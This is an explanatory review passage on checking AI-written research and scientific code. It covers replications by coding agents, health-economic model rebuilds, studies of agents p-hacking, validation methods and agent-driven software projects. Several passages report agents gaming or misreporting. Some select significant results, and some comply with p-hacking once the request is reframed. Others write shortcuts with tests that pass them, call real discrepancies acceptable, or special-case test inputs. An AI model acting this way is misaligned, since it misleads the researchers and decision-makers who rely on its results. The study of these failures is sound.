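Claude Code reproduced the original estimates exactly from the original data. It had to find new data to extend the paper to the elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024. It correctly dated the adoption of California's postal voting scheme in 29 of 30 counties. It got the date wrong for Imperial County, where Straus at first made the same mistake because the state's website was unclear. For the elections on which both Claude Code and Straus collected data, Claude Code's vote shares and turnout figures had a correlation of more than 0.999 with his.

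The agent's most important mistake was leaving out the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and the Senate in Utah and Washington, although the original paper had used such races. It also based turnout on votes for president, which was not the original definition. The table compares some of the estimated effects of universal postal voting, in percentage points.

| Outcome and method | Original paper | Claude Code's extension | Straus, same definition | Straus, wider definition |
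|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share, curved county trends | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Turnout, no county trends | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Turnout, straight county trends | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The mistakes did not change the main conclusions that turnout rose and that most of the apparent Democratic advantage disappeared once the analysis allowed for each county's existing trends. But one of the agent's turnout estimates was a third higher than Straus's, which could matter to someone who needed to know the size of the effect.

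The last column of the table shows a different problem. In 2020 California sent every voter a ballot because of the pandemic, and it later made this permanent. Claude Code still counted a county as having universal postal voting only if it had joined the earlier scheme. When Straus tried the wider definition, the estimate for the Democratic vote share rose from 0.4 to 0.9 points, whereas correcting the agent's data had moved it only from 0.3 to 0.4. The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.4 points, so all these estimates are rather uncertain. The code applied its definition correctly, but the definition no longer matched what had happened in California, which is a failure of validation. Hall has since made a tool that lets readers try their own design choices (Grossmann 2026, *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*).

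The agent did much worse on analyses that the original paper did not contain. It skipped a comparison Hall had asked for of the periods before and after 2018. It never calculated turnout for 2022, although it had the vote and population figures. For one analysis, its paper describes a sample of only the California counties that eventually joined the scheme. The code explicitly includes counties that never joined, which a reader could not discover from the paper alone.

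The previous example covered a single paper, and one of that paper's original authors helped judge the result. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write new analysis code for 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. With the three best agents, the new coefficient had the same sign as the published one more than 85% of the time and fell within the published 95% interval more than 70% of the time. That interval is a generous tolerance because it allows for variation between samples. A reproduction uses the same sample, so correct code should come very close to the published number. Some of the misses may be due to papers that describe their methods incompletely.

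### Health-economic models

Incomplete descriptions are a particular problem in health economics, where researchers have tried to have AI systems rebuild published models. These models estimate whether a treatment is worth its price. A typical one divides patients among states such as stable, worse and dead, moves some of them between states each month or year, and adds up the costs and the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. The main result is usually a ratio,

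extra cost per QALY = (C₁ − C₀) / (Q₁ − Q₀),

where C₁ and Q₁ are the average cost and QALYs with the new treatment, and C₀ and Q₀ are those with the old one.

Dividing by a small difference magnifies errors. Suppose the new treatment costs 10,000 euros more and raises QALYs from 1.00 to 1.20, which gives 50,000 euros per QALY. If the code overstates the QALYs of the old treatment by 5.8%, the difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.142 and the ratio rises to about 70,000 euros. *Using the r-hta-markov-replicator Skill*, a health economist's case study of a model that Claude wrote for a muscle disease, reports an error of this size. The cost of the new drug came within 1% of the published figure, but QALYs under conventional treatment were 5.8% too high because of the way the code converted symptom scores into quality of life.

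*Artificial Intelligence to Automate Health Economic Modelling* (Reason, Rawlinson and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, programmed published cancer models several times. Of 15 versions of a kidney cancer model, nine had no errors and four had a single minor one. The error-free versions came within 1% of the published ratios. *Exploring The Feasibility Of Generative Artificial Intelligence In Replicating Health Economic Models* (Samur, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a GPT-4-based system read a paper on a bowel disease. The system extracted the costs well but had more trouble with the health states and the probabilities of moving between them.

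Newer AI models more easily write code that runs. In *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life* (Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5 rebuilt a model of the antidepressant venlafaxine from a PDF of the published paper. The code ran the first time but did not reproduce the published results. When the researchers asked which parameters the paper had not fully reported, ChatGPT identified the relapse rate on placebo, background mortality and the price of the drug. It then chose plausible values for these that made the results match.

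This kind of fitting weakens the test, because a fitted parameter can hide a bug. Suppose a published model has patients take a drug for 12 months at 100 euros a month, a total of 1,200 euros, but the paper does not report the price. If the new code counts only ten months, fitting the price gives 120 euros, and the total still matches. A user in a country where the drug costs 50 euros a month would get 500 euros instead of 600. Besides checking the match, Hawkins and colleagues inspected the code and replicated the model independently. Three of the four worked for the drug company Viatris.

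*Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools to Support Health Economic* (2026) compares Claude and GPT-5.5 on three structures of a cancer model. The difference in QALYs between treatments ranged from 82.5% to 105.8% of the published value. Claude came closer on all three structures. If the costs were exactly right, a QALY difference at 82.5% of the published value would make the cost per QALY gained 21% too high.

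In *Validating Generative AI (Claude-in-Excel Add-in) for Building Health Economic Models in Excel* (2026), an experienced modeller needed four to eight hours to build a model with Claude, and improvements levelled off after about six complex prompts. The study calls Claude a capable assistant but warns that relying on it too heavily can introduce significant errors. Routine updates seem easier. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Automate the Adaptation of Excel Health Economic Models*, by Rawlinson, Teitsson and colleagues, an AI system made 110 of 113 changes correctly when updating the reports that accompany three health economic models.

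### Correct code and misleading results

An analysis can mislead even if its code has no bugs. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the right answer from the integrity to report it under pressure. The usual example of poor integrity is p-hacking, or trying many analyses and reporting the most impressive as if it were the only one. The name comes from the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

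*p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying p-hacking, includes an invented dataset in which a policy has no effect. It lists 25,920 defensible ways to analyse the data, which differ, for example, in how they define the outcome and calculate standard errors. Of these, 1,268 (4.9%) give a significant result, about as many as chance should produce. Any of those 1,268 programs could pass a perfect check against its specification. The lowest p-value is 0.001, but the same search on other data with no effect finds one at least that low 64% of the time.

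In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher and colleagues tested whether coding agents would search through possible analyses for significant results. According to the summary in *p-hacking-skills*, they ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused a direct request for significant results and called it misconduct. But when the researchers described the same search as a legitimate statistical exercise, both agents complied and wrote code that ran the possible analyses and ranked them by significance.

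That code did what the user asked, so a reviewer looking for bugs would find none. Comparing the code with the specification exposes the discounting bug in the flood barrier example, but it does not help here, because a specification that leaves the control variables open permits thousands of programs. The reader needs to know how many of them the agent tried. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) found selection after the fact, misused metrics and other faults in two open-source systems that carry out research projects.

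Agents may also select results when nobody pushes them to. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in a dataset of 100 people. It compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). A search like this can easily turn up a significant result by chance. For example, 20 unrelated variables form 190 pairs, and we'd expect nine or ten of those to have a p-value below 0.05.

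In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents running newer models simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, whereas a single analysis chosen in advance would do so 5% of the time. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this was not enough because they had chosen the tests after looking at the data.

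Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that exploits the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Take one fixed analysis and suppose there is no real effect. The probability that its p-value is at most t is then t. Among the cases in which the agent chooses to report this analysis, Bayes' rule gives

P(p ≤ t, given that the agent chose it) = λt,

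where λ is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at most t, divided by the overall probability that it chooses it. The researchers estimate λ by running the agent again on many random subsamples of the data. If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the same choice every time.

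An agent's written conclusion can also change while its estimates stay almost the same. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told agents to favour the defensible analysis that best supported a hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significant in the expected direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance, but the agent's verdict on the hypothesis reversed. The instruction had little effect on Codex's estimates or verdicts.

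### Comparison with people and newer models

People also do badly on some of these tasks. On KramaBench, one of the three benchmarks that Yan and colleagues used, human experts scored 0.77 out of 1. RADAR scored 0.72 with the AI model used for the main tests and 0.74 with GPT-5.6 Luna. People and AI also make some of the same kinds of error. Claude Code left out elections, much as Reinhart and Rogoff left countries out of their average. Its paper also didn't match its code, and Brodeur and colleagues found similar mismatches in published articles.

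The number of errors may grow even as agents get more reliable, because they work so fast. A team that completes ten analyses a year and makes a serious error in a quarter of them produces two or three faulty ones. If agents let the team complete 100 a year with an error rate of 5%, it produces five. People who wrote the code themselves may remember why they dropped a variable or merged two files. Straus and Hall say Claude Code did not keep detailed enough records of such decisions, though they think their prompt may have been part of the cause.

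Many of the error rates in this section come from models well below the best of late 2026. Yan and colleagues counted 405 silent errors with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model so cheap that running RADAR on all 104 KramaBench tasks cost $1.16. Nixon and colleagues deliberately chose small models, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Better models help, as DS-STAR scored 0.36 on KramaBench with GPT-4.1 mini and 0.53 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The 42% and 45% figures are therefore not estimates of a leading model's error rate. The refusals that Asher and colleagues observed may also have changed, since both agents used models from several releases ago.

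The newest models will probably make fewer slips such as turning −1 into 1, but it is less clear how much they will reduce errors caused by missing information. A more capable model still cannot find a relapse rate that a paper does not report, and it can only guess which year a vague question refers to. Selective reporting also persists in better models, as the results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol show.

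## Comparing results with known answers and trusted code

The researchers who tested agents on solved tasks knew the right answers in advance. An analyst who asks for a new model does not, but usually knows the right answer to a smaller or simpler version of the problem.

The most reliable known answer is one calculated by hand, because it depends only on the specification. In the flood barrier example, a single benefit of 103 million euros one year from now is worth exactly 100 million today. Code that numbers the years from zero returns 103 million, so this test exposes the bug, though it covers only one input.

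An exact formula covers more. If the benefit is the same amount B every year for T years, the discounted total is

B × (1 − 1.03^(−T)) / 0.03.

For 5 million euros a year over 30 years, the formula gives 98.0 million and the faulty code gives 100.9 million. A tester can repeat the comparison for hundreds of values of B and T, but the formula only applies when benefits are constant. Many models have special cases like this with known answers. In an epidemic model with transmission set to zero, for example, infections should fall at exactly the recovery rate.

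For some standard calculations, an institution has published a certified dataset with carefully calculated results. Otherwise the analyst may have to rely on a reference implementation, existing trusted code for the same calculation. This code accepts almost any input, including messy real data, but it is the weakest evidence of the four because it may contain its own errors.

### Certified datasets

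The best-known certified datasets are the Statistical Reference Datasets from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *STRD Background Information*, the institute produced them because companies were worried about the numerical accuracy of statistical software. The datasets cover summary statistics, linear regression, nonlinear regression and analysis of variance (a method for comparing group averages).

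The usual score is the log relative error, which SAS, a maker of statistical software, defines as

LRE = −log₁₀(|e − c| / |c|),

where e is the program's result and c is the correct value. The score is roughly the number of correct significant digits. If the correct value is 0.1 and the program returns 0.1000001, the relative error is one millionth and the LRE is 6.

One of the harder datasets, which appears in a test log from the software company Stata, consists of 1,001 numbers that differ only in the last decimal place. Their mean is exactly 10,000,000.2 and their standard deviation is exactly 0.1. To calculate a standard deviation, a program needs the sum of squared deviations from the mean, for which textbooks give two equivalent formulas:

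Σ(x − x̄)² = Σx² − n·x̄².

The right-hand side is convenient because the program reads the data only once. But both of its terms are about 10¹⁷ here, and the usual number format can represent numbers of that size only in steps of 16. The computed difference is therefore a multiple of 16, while the true difference is 10. If the program gets 16, the standard deviation comes out as 0.126 and the LRE is 0.6, so not even the first digit is reliable.

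NIST's *Univariate Summary Statistics* calls this cancellation error. The left-hand formula gets about eight digits right and can't do much better, because the computer rounds each number slightly when storing it. On ordinary data, such as people's heights, the two formulas agree closely, so an analyst could use the bad one for years without noticing.

The economist Bruce McCullough combined these datasets with tests of random number generators and probability distributions. *Assessing the Reliability of Statistical Software* (McCullough, 1999) reports the results for three leading packages, SAS, SPSS and S-Plus. He found weaknesses in the random number generators of all three, in the correlation procedure of S-Plus, and in the analysis of variance and nonlinear regression routines of SAS and SPSS. He tested the econometrics package SHAZAM the same year, and its makers responded by improving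 its variance calculation and publishing new results for the dataset above.

A coding agent that calls an established library benefits from decades of corrections. An agent that writes its own routine, perhaps to make a program faster, may repeat a mistake that established libraries have already fixed. Certified datasets can catch these mistakes with little effort, but they exist for only a few algorithms (Spectroscopy, 2025). They also test only the arithmetic, so a program that passes every test can still run the regression on the wrong variable.

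### Manufactured solutions

Many scientific and policy models contain differential equations, which describe how fast quantities change. Most of these equations have no exact formula for the solution, so the code approximates it in small time steps. In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester creates a known answer for such code by choosing a solution and working backwards to the inputs that would produce it.

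Imagine a lake containing y tonnes of a pollutant. The pollutant washes out at a rate of y tonnes a year, while a factory adds s(t) tonnes a year:

dy/dt = −y + s(t).

The tester chooses y = t² as the solution. Its rate of change is 2t, so the equation holds if s(t) = 2t + t². Given this inflow and a clean lake at the start, the code should return exactly 1 tonne after one year. This equation is easy to solve, but the method also works for equations nobody can solve, because the tester only has to differentiate the chosen function. If a model has no inflow to adjust, the tester adds an artificial term to the equation.

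Repeating the test with different step sizes makes it much better at detecting mistakes in the code. The error of a method of order p is roughly proportional to hᵖ, where h is the step size, so halving the step should divide a second-order method's error by four. The midpoint method is second-order. It estimates the state of the lake halfway through each step and uses the rate of change at that point. The table shows the errors after one year for correct code and for code that takes the inflow from the start of each step instead of the middle.

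| Step (years) | Error of correct code (tonnes) | Error of faulty code (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00166 | −0.102 |
| 0.05 | 0.00041 | −0.050 |
| 0.025 | 0.00010 | −0.025 |

Halving the step divides the correct code's error by just over four, but the faulty code's error by only two. At the smallest step, the faulty result is 2.5% too low, which a 5% tolerance would accept. An even smaller step would shrink that error further, but the ratio would remain close to two. If the code had the wrong washout rate, the error would hardly depend on the step and the ratio would approach one.

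The steps must be small enough for the proportionality to hold, but not so small that rounding error dominates. The chosen solution must test every part of the code. If the tester had chosen y = 1, the inflow would have been constant, and the faulty code would have given exactly the right answer. The tester must also derive the inflow from the equation in the specification, not the one in the code.

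### Tolerances and identical output

An analyst should set the tolerance before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever difference appears. A good first step is to ask why two correct programs would differ. If rounding is the only reason, they will often agree to ten digits or more, so even a tolerance of one part in a billion is loose.

An unexplained gap is worth investigating even if it is far too small to matter in the test, because the same error may be material elsewhere. The growth-rate error, for example, was 0.2% after one year and 8% after 40. A tolerance set just below the size of a material error can miss errors like this.

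Simulations with random numbers need a wider tolerance. If each program runs n times and single runs have standard deviation σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A tolerance of three standard errors gives a false alarm about 0.3% of the time. To catch a bias of size δ with 98% probability, δ has to be about five standard errors, which requires

n = 50σ²/δ².

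Reliably detecting a 3% bias in a model whose runs vary by 20% takes about 2,200 runs of each program. With 100 runs of each, the tolerance would be over 8%, so the test would usually miss the bias.

Some changes should not affect the output, such as reorganising a program's files or changing how it writes results to disk. After such a change, the analyst should require identical output. Any difference is then a bug, so nobody has to judge whether it is acceptable. Small differences are acceptable, however, if the new code adds numbers in a different order. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6.

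### Comparing ensembles of a chaotic model

In a chaotic model, a difference in the last digit grows until two correct runs look completely different. The Community Earth System Model (CESM), a climate model with about 1.5 million lines of code, is chaotic. Moving it to another computer changes the rounding, and after a short time no fixed tolerance can distinguish the effects of a bug from the effects of rounding. Its developers used to check the model on a new machine by simulating about 400 years and asking a senior climate scientist to approve the results.

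Baker, Hammerling and colleagues describe a faster and more objective test in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (2015). They ran 151 one-year simulations with a trusted version of the model, changing the starting temperatures in each by a random amount on the order of 10⁻¹⁴. The spread of this ensemble shows how much correct runs can differ.

The test uses yearly global averages of 120 variables, such as cloud cover. Many of these rise and fall together, so the test converts them into uncorrelated combinations, called principal components, and uses the first 50. A developer runs the new version three times. A component fails if it is more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's mean in at least two of the three runs. The new version fails if at least three components fail.

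These rules keep false alarms rare. A normally distributed component has a 4.6% chance of being that far out in one run, and a 0.6% chance of being that far out in at least two of three runs. Among 50 independent components, we'd expect 0.3 failures, and the probability of three or more is about 0.35%. Baker and colleagues found a false alarm rate of 0.5% in their own simulations.

Five harmless changes, such as a different compiler, passed the test. Of 11 changes to settings that scientists expected to alter the climate, ten failed, most by a wide margin. The exception was a change to horizontal diffusion, which mainly affects small-scale patterns and extremes such as heavy rain, so the yearly global averages barely moved.

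The test has also found real bugs. Developers replaced the model's sea ice code with a new version that was not supposed to change the climate, and the model clearly failed the test with all three compilers. The developers then found several errors in a mode that the sea ice code's own tests had not covered. But three of nine other machine set-ups also failed, all narrowly. That is far more than a false alarm rate of 0.5% would produce, so an ensemble from a single machine probably understates how much correct runs can vary.

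Later versions of the test need less computing. One compares runs after only nine time steps, according to ESMCI's *CESM-ECT (CESM Ensemble Consistency Test)*. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to another model, MPAS, in *The ensemble consistency test*.

### Eight projects with coding agents

OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (July 2026) announced a field report on eight projects in which scientists used coding agents to maintain, speed up or rewrite scientific software, mostly for genetics. Most teams had an original program to compare with. Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, who wrote the report, collected the accounts after the fact and did not reproduce every result. People are more likely to write up projects that went well, and several of the authors work for OpenAI, which sells one of the agents. The report therefore can't be used to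 estimate how often such projects succeed, but it describes in detail which checks caught errors.

MHCflurry is a machine-learning model that predicts which protein fragments the immune system's T cells are likely to encounter. Two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, took turns writing and reviewing code to move it to a different software library. The new code could load the old model's learned parameters unchanged, so any difference in the predictions had to come from the code. The old and new predictions agreed within a very small tolerance on the 315 combinations of protein fragment and immune gene variant that the team compared. Many of the discrepancies found earlier in the work came from different default settings in the two libraries.

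Rustar-aligner is a rewrite of STAR, a program that finds where short stretches of RNA sequence, called reads, belong in a genome. The AI agents working on the rewrite stalled at about 90% agreement with STAR because several bugs overlapped. Fixing one bug made the test results worse, so the agents undid the fix. The team had an agent add diagnostic output to both programs and followed single reads until the programs diverged. One bug was a ">=" where STAR has ">". Agreement on 10,000 yeast reads eventually exceeded 99.8%, not counting cases where STAR chooses at random between equally good positions.

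That score covered only five properties of each read. The team then ran rustar-aligner in a standard analysis pipeline and found that it added 33 to a quality score that was not among the five, which doubled the reported average quality. Missing information also made later estimates of gene activity worse.

RustQC replaces 15 programs that check the quality of RNA data, and cut the time for one large sample from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes. Philip Ewels, who led the work, ran the same pipeline with the old and new programs and compared values, column headings and file names. The AI agent had usually detected the remaining small differences but labelled them "acceptable", so he never relied on its assessment of its own output.

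Even this comparison missed errors. The company Seqera released RustQC on 1 April 2026 and described its output as numerically identical to that of the original programs. It fixed two errors in the output the next day, according to its *RustQC Changelog* (2026). A summary of read counts used the wrong statistics, and a histogram calculation left out the bin for values beyond the normal range.

Hifiasm assembles a genome from long pieces of DNA sequence. An OpenAI researcher asked GPT-5.5 to speed it up and judged quality by whether the new version placed the pieces in almost exactly the same order as the original program. Some early proposals saved time by correcting fewer errors or by hard-coding data structure sizes to suit the small development dataset. The best version was 25% faster on synthetic data held back from development and 15% faster on human data. The order of the pieces is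 only a proxy for quality, but the number of overlaps found in the human data also differed from the original by only 43 in 10.77 million.

HI.SIM, which simulates DNA sequencing, was the only project with almost no human involvement. The agent made the program 31% faster and wrote the tests itself. This was fairly safe because the new output had to match the original byte for byte, which left nothing to interpret. But the agent also chose the test cases, and the output could still differ on workloads other than the four it tested.

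In the other seven projects, people decided when the work was finished, and Li and colleagues conclude that the agents' own assessments were not reliable evidence that it was. While writing a data compression library, an agent repeatedly wrote incorrect shortcuts and tests that those shortcuts passed, and the developer noticed only by reading the code. In HelixForge, a program that inserts known mutations into genetic data, a faulty check raised a false alarm, and the agents changed the insertion code, which was not at fault. Most of the projects used models several months older than the best models of late 2026, so current agents may judge their own work somewhat better.

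### Errors that comparison misses

A reference implementation can be wrong, and an agent that works from its source code may copy the mistake. Seqera's *AI & Provenance* explains that its agents had the source code of every program that RustQC replaces. They needed it to reproduce undocumented behaviour, but a bug in one of the originals could easily have been copied into RustQC, and comparing the two programs' results would not have revealed it.

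Requiring agreement with a flawed reference can also make better code look worse. In a benchmark by HelixForge's developers, the frequency of the inserted mutations differed from the requested frequency by 0.034 on average with HelixForge and by 0.076 with BamSurgeon, an older program. A test that required HelixForge to match BamSurgeon would have counted this improvement as a fault. When two programs disagree, the analyst has to check them against the specification or a case with an exact answer to find out which is right.

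Comparison also checks the code only on the inputs that someone tried. Public Health England's program would have passed any test with fewer than about 1,400 cases per template. RustQC's benchmarks focus on human data and particular versions of the original programs, and Seqera warns that it has not formally validated RustQC on other organisms. Real data helps because it contains oddities that a tester would not think to invent. Ewels found that many errors appeared only in large real datasets.

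Finally, errors can cancel out in a summary. If a tax model overestimates revenue by 2 billion euros in the north of a country and underestimates it by 2 billion in the south, the national total is exactly right and will pass a comparison at any tolerance. But a government that uses the model to divide money between the regions will get the shares wrong. Comparing the regions separately exposes both errors, and comparing the output of each step shows where they began.

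## Testing or proving properties the code must have

A model of next winter's epidemic may have no exact solution, no certified dataset and no older program to compare it with. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs like this "non-testable" in a 1982 paper, because nobody can say what the correct output is. But a tester can often tell that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. If sorting the input table changes a spending projection, the code has a bug.

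Sorting the table is an example of a metamorphic relation, a known link between the outputs for two related inputs. Another is sin(x) = sin(π − x). A tester can run a sine routine on x and π − x and check that the results agree, without knowing the sine of either.

### Deriving properties from a model's equations

Suppose a health ministry asks a coding agent for a program that projects the cost of hospital care during an epidemic. In each region, P(t) is the number of patients at the end of day t. Every day a new patients arrive, a share r of the existing patients recover and a share m die:

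P(t) = P(t−1) − r·P(t−1) − m·P(t−1) + a.

If one patient costs c euros a day, the cost over T days is

c × (P(1) + P(2) + … + P(T)).

The recovery rate is 0.09 a day. The death rate is 0.07 a week, which the program should convert to 0.01 a day. The North starts with 400 patients, admits 100 a day and pays 1,000 euros per patient per day. The South starts with 200, admits 50 a day and pays 800 euros. The prices are in a separate table, so the program has to join the two tables by region name. The correct total cost over 30 days is 34.8 million euros.

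A tester can first look for quantities the equations conserve. Every patient stays, recovers or dies, so starting patients plus admissions must equal final patients plus recoveries and deaths. The tester can then check the units. The term m·P(t−1) is a number of deaths per day only if m is a daily rate. Setting a term to zero or holding a quantity constant gives limiting cases to test. If P(t) equals P(t−1), the first equation gives P = a / (r + m), so when r + m is 0.1, a region with 1,000 patients and 100 admissions a day should stay at 1,000.

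The equations don't depend on the date, so a 30-day run should give the same total cost as a 10-day run followed by a 20-day run that starts with the remaining patients. The equations are also the same for every region, so two regions with identical inputs must have identical costs. Admissions enter with a plus sign, so raising them can never lower the cost. Reordering the regions should not change the total, and converting the prices to another currency should multiply it by the exchange rate.

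Suppose the program has one of three bugs: it uses the weekly death rate as a daily rate, the join duplicates the South's row because the price table lists the South twice, or the loop stops after 29 days. In the table of tests, those for a constant number of patients and for splitting the run use only the North.

| Test | Weekly rate used as daily | South duplicated | Last day missing |
|---|---|---|---|
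| Patients in equal patients out | pass | fail | fail |
| 1,000 patients stay at 1,000 | fail | pass | pass |
| 30 days cost the same as 10 plus 20 | pass | pass | fail |
| Identical regions cost the same | pass | fail | pass |
| More admissions never cost less | pass | pass | pass |
| Row order makes no difference | pass | pass | pass |
| Cost scales with the currency | pass | pass | pass |
| Projected cost (correct: €34.8 million) | €24.6 million | €44.7 million | €33.4 million |

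The wrong death rate reduces 1,000 patients to 940 after one day. If each run misses a day, the single run covers 29 days, but the split run covers only 28 (9 plus 19).

The conservation test works only if the tester takes the numbers of starting patients and admissions from the input file. The file implies 600 patients at the start and 150 admissions a day, or 5,100 people in 30 days. The program with the duplicated row accounts for 6,800 people, and the program with the missing day accounts for 4,950. If the tester used the program's own count of admissions instead, the totals would balance for both programs.

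The last three tests catch none of these bugs but would catch others. Changing the row order exposes code that matches two tables by position, as the chemists' scripts matched their files. Changing the currency exposes a price typed directly into the code.

A fourth bug could pass every test in the table. Suppose the program counts patients at the start of each day instead of the end, so it adds up P(0) to P(29) instead of P(1) to P(30). Because the number of patients is rising, the projected cost is 34.0 million euros, which is 2.3% too low. The first two tests pass because the patient numbers are correct. The test that splits the run also passes, because a 10-day run and a 20-day run together cover days 0 to 29, as the single run does.

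A hand calculation catches this bug. If a region starts with no patients and admits 100 on the first day at 1,000 euros each, one day should cost 100,000 euros, but the faulty program returns zero. Slightly wrong equations can satisfy every property on even a long list, so it's worth also testing a few small cases with known answers.

### Checking data where tables meet

The tests above caught the duplicated South only because it changed a total or a comparison between regions. A check at the join is simpler and shows where the problem is. Each region should match exactly one price, so the region names in the price table must be unique, and the joined table must have as many rows as the table of regions.

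Counting rows does not always catch a faulty join. Suppose the price table lists the South twice and spells North as "Nord". A join that drops unmatched rows then loses the North and doubles the South, so two rows go in and two come out, and the projected cost is 19.9 million euros. Adding up the patients before and after the join exposes both faults, because the total falls from 600 to 400.

The Python library pandas can enforce part of this. If the programmer adds an option declaring the join to be many-to-one, the program stops when a price appears twice. Yan and colleagues' agent RADAR applies similar checks to its own merges. *Towards Automatically Inferring Constraints to Identify Implicit Assumptions in Data* (2026) proposes software that would find the assumptions in an existing script by analysing the code and turn them into checks that run with it.

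### Relations in random simulations

Statistical metamorphic testing suits models that use random numbers. The tester runs each version of the input many times and compares the averages. In *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022), Clark, Prifling and colleagues applied this method to Covasim, a simulation of individual people that informed Covid policy in several countries.

In one test, Covasim simulated a population of 50,000 people, 30 times with vaccines for everybody and 30 times with vaccines for older people first. The testers expected more infections when older people came first, because younger people spread the virus more, but no increase in vaccinations. Infections rose by about 2,400, as expected, but the number of people vaccinated also rose, by about 484,000, which is nearly ten times the simulated population.

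Covasim already had tests that ran 88% of its code, but its vaccine tests only drew graphs for a person to inspect. The developers fixed the bug after Clark and colleagues reported it. Testing a much simpler property, that a model can't vaccinate more people than it contains, would also have exposed it.

Relations can be wrong too. Clark and colleagues tested a program that draws random lines across a window and counts the resulting polygons per unit of area. According to an earlier study, doubling the density of lines should quadruple this number, but in the smallest window it rose only 2.6-fold. They concluded that the relation was probably wrong, because few lines cross a very small window, and that it should specify a minimum window size. When a test fails, somebody therefore has to find out whether the code or the tester's understanding of the model is wrong.

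### Generating the inputs automatically

A tester who picks inputs by hand tends to pick ordinary ones. In property-based testing, the tester describes the allowed inputs and a property the code must have, and a program generates many inputs to look for one that violates the property. For the hospital model, it might try thousands of combinations of patients, admissions and rates, including zero admissions and a one-day run.

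If a bug affects a share q of the generated inputs, n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A bug that affects one input in a thousand escapes 100 tests 90% of the time and 3,000 tests 5% of the time. These figures apply only to inputs like those the generator produces. If the generator never produces a duplicated region, no number of tests will find the fault in the join.

Choosing good properties takes time and knowledge of the code, which has limited the method's use. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave this work to a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.1. The agent read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, looked for properties the code was supposed to have, wrote tests and ran them. When a test failed, the agent judged whether the fault was in the code or the test before writing a bug report.

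The agent wrote 984 bug reports. Another run of the same model scored them, and two of the researchers reviewed 50 chosen at random from the top 80%. They judged that 56% of these described valid bugs and that 32% were valid and worth reporting to the developers. Their first judgements often differed, which shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a bug in somebody else's code. Of the 21 reports that scored highest under a later scheme, 18 were valid.

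Maaz and colleagues put the cost at about $10 per valid bug, but this assumes the 56% rate also holds for the lowest-scoring fifth of reports, which they left out of the sample. If none of those were valid, the cost would be about $12. Either figure is low compared with the cost of an hour of a programmer's time.

One of the bugs was in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, in the function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. This distribution describes how long a randomly drifting quantity takes to reach a given level, so its values can't be negative, but the agent found inputs for which NumPy returned negative values. The cause was cancellation error, which also spoils the one-pass formula for the standard deviation. NumPy's developers accepted a correction. In another package, a function that should have split a collection into pieces returned the first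 piece repeatedly, so a user could have analysed the same data several times without seeing an error message.

The agent also tested properties that the developers had not intended. It reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The developers replied that this was deliberate, because the function can give dates in the old Julian calendar, though they agreed it was confusing. An agent can only guess what the code is for, so its reports are most useful to someone who knows what the code is meant to do.

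### When passing tests means little

In the summer of 2026, a community of programmers held a competition for fast code to factorise matrices on graphics chips. The task was to write a matrix A as the product of two matrices, Q and R, where the columns of Q have length one and are at right angles to each other, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Anyone can test a result without knowing the right answer, by checking that the columns of Q meet these conditions and that multiplying Q by R gives A.

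The competition was open to people and their AI agents. The winning program was 107 times faster than the baseline, which used a routine from the chip maker NVIDIA. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested the five best entries on 1,050 further cases, using the organisers' test generator and the same accuracy limits. All five had passed every test in the competition, but the winner failed 155 of the new cases and the others failed 46, 327, 3 and 357, while the baseline failed none.

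The competition tested the right properties, but on only 34 cases. If these had been random draws, a program that fails 3 cases in 1,050 would have passed all of them 91% of the time. The inputs were not really new either, because four of the five programs contained special code for the kinds of matrices the organisers' generator produced. One program checked a few matrices in a batch and, if they matched a known pattern, factorised only 768 of their 1,024 columns. A coding agent that can see the test inputs might find shortcuts like this without being told to cheat, so the final tests should use inputs it has not seen.

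### Static checks

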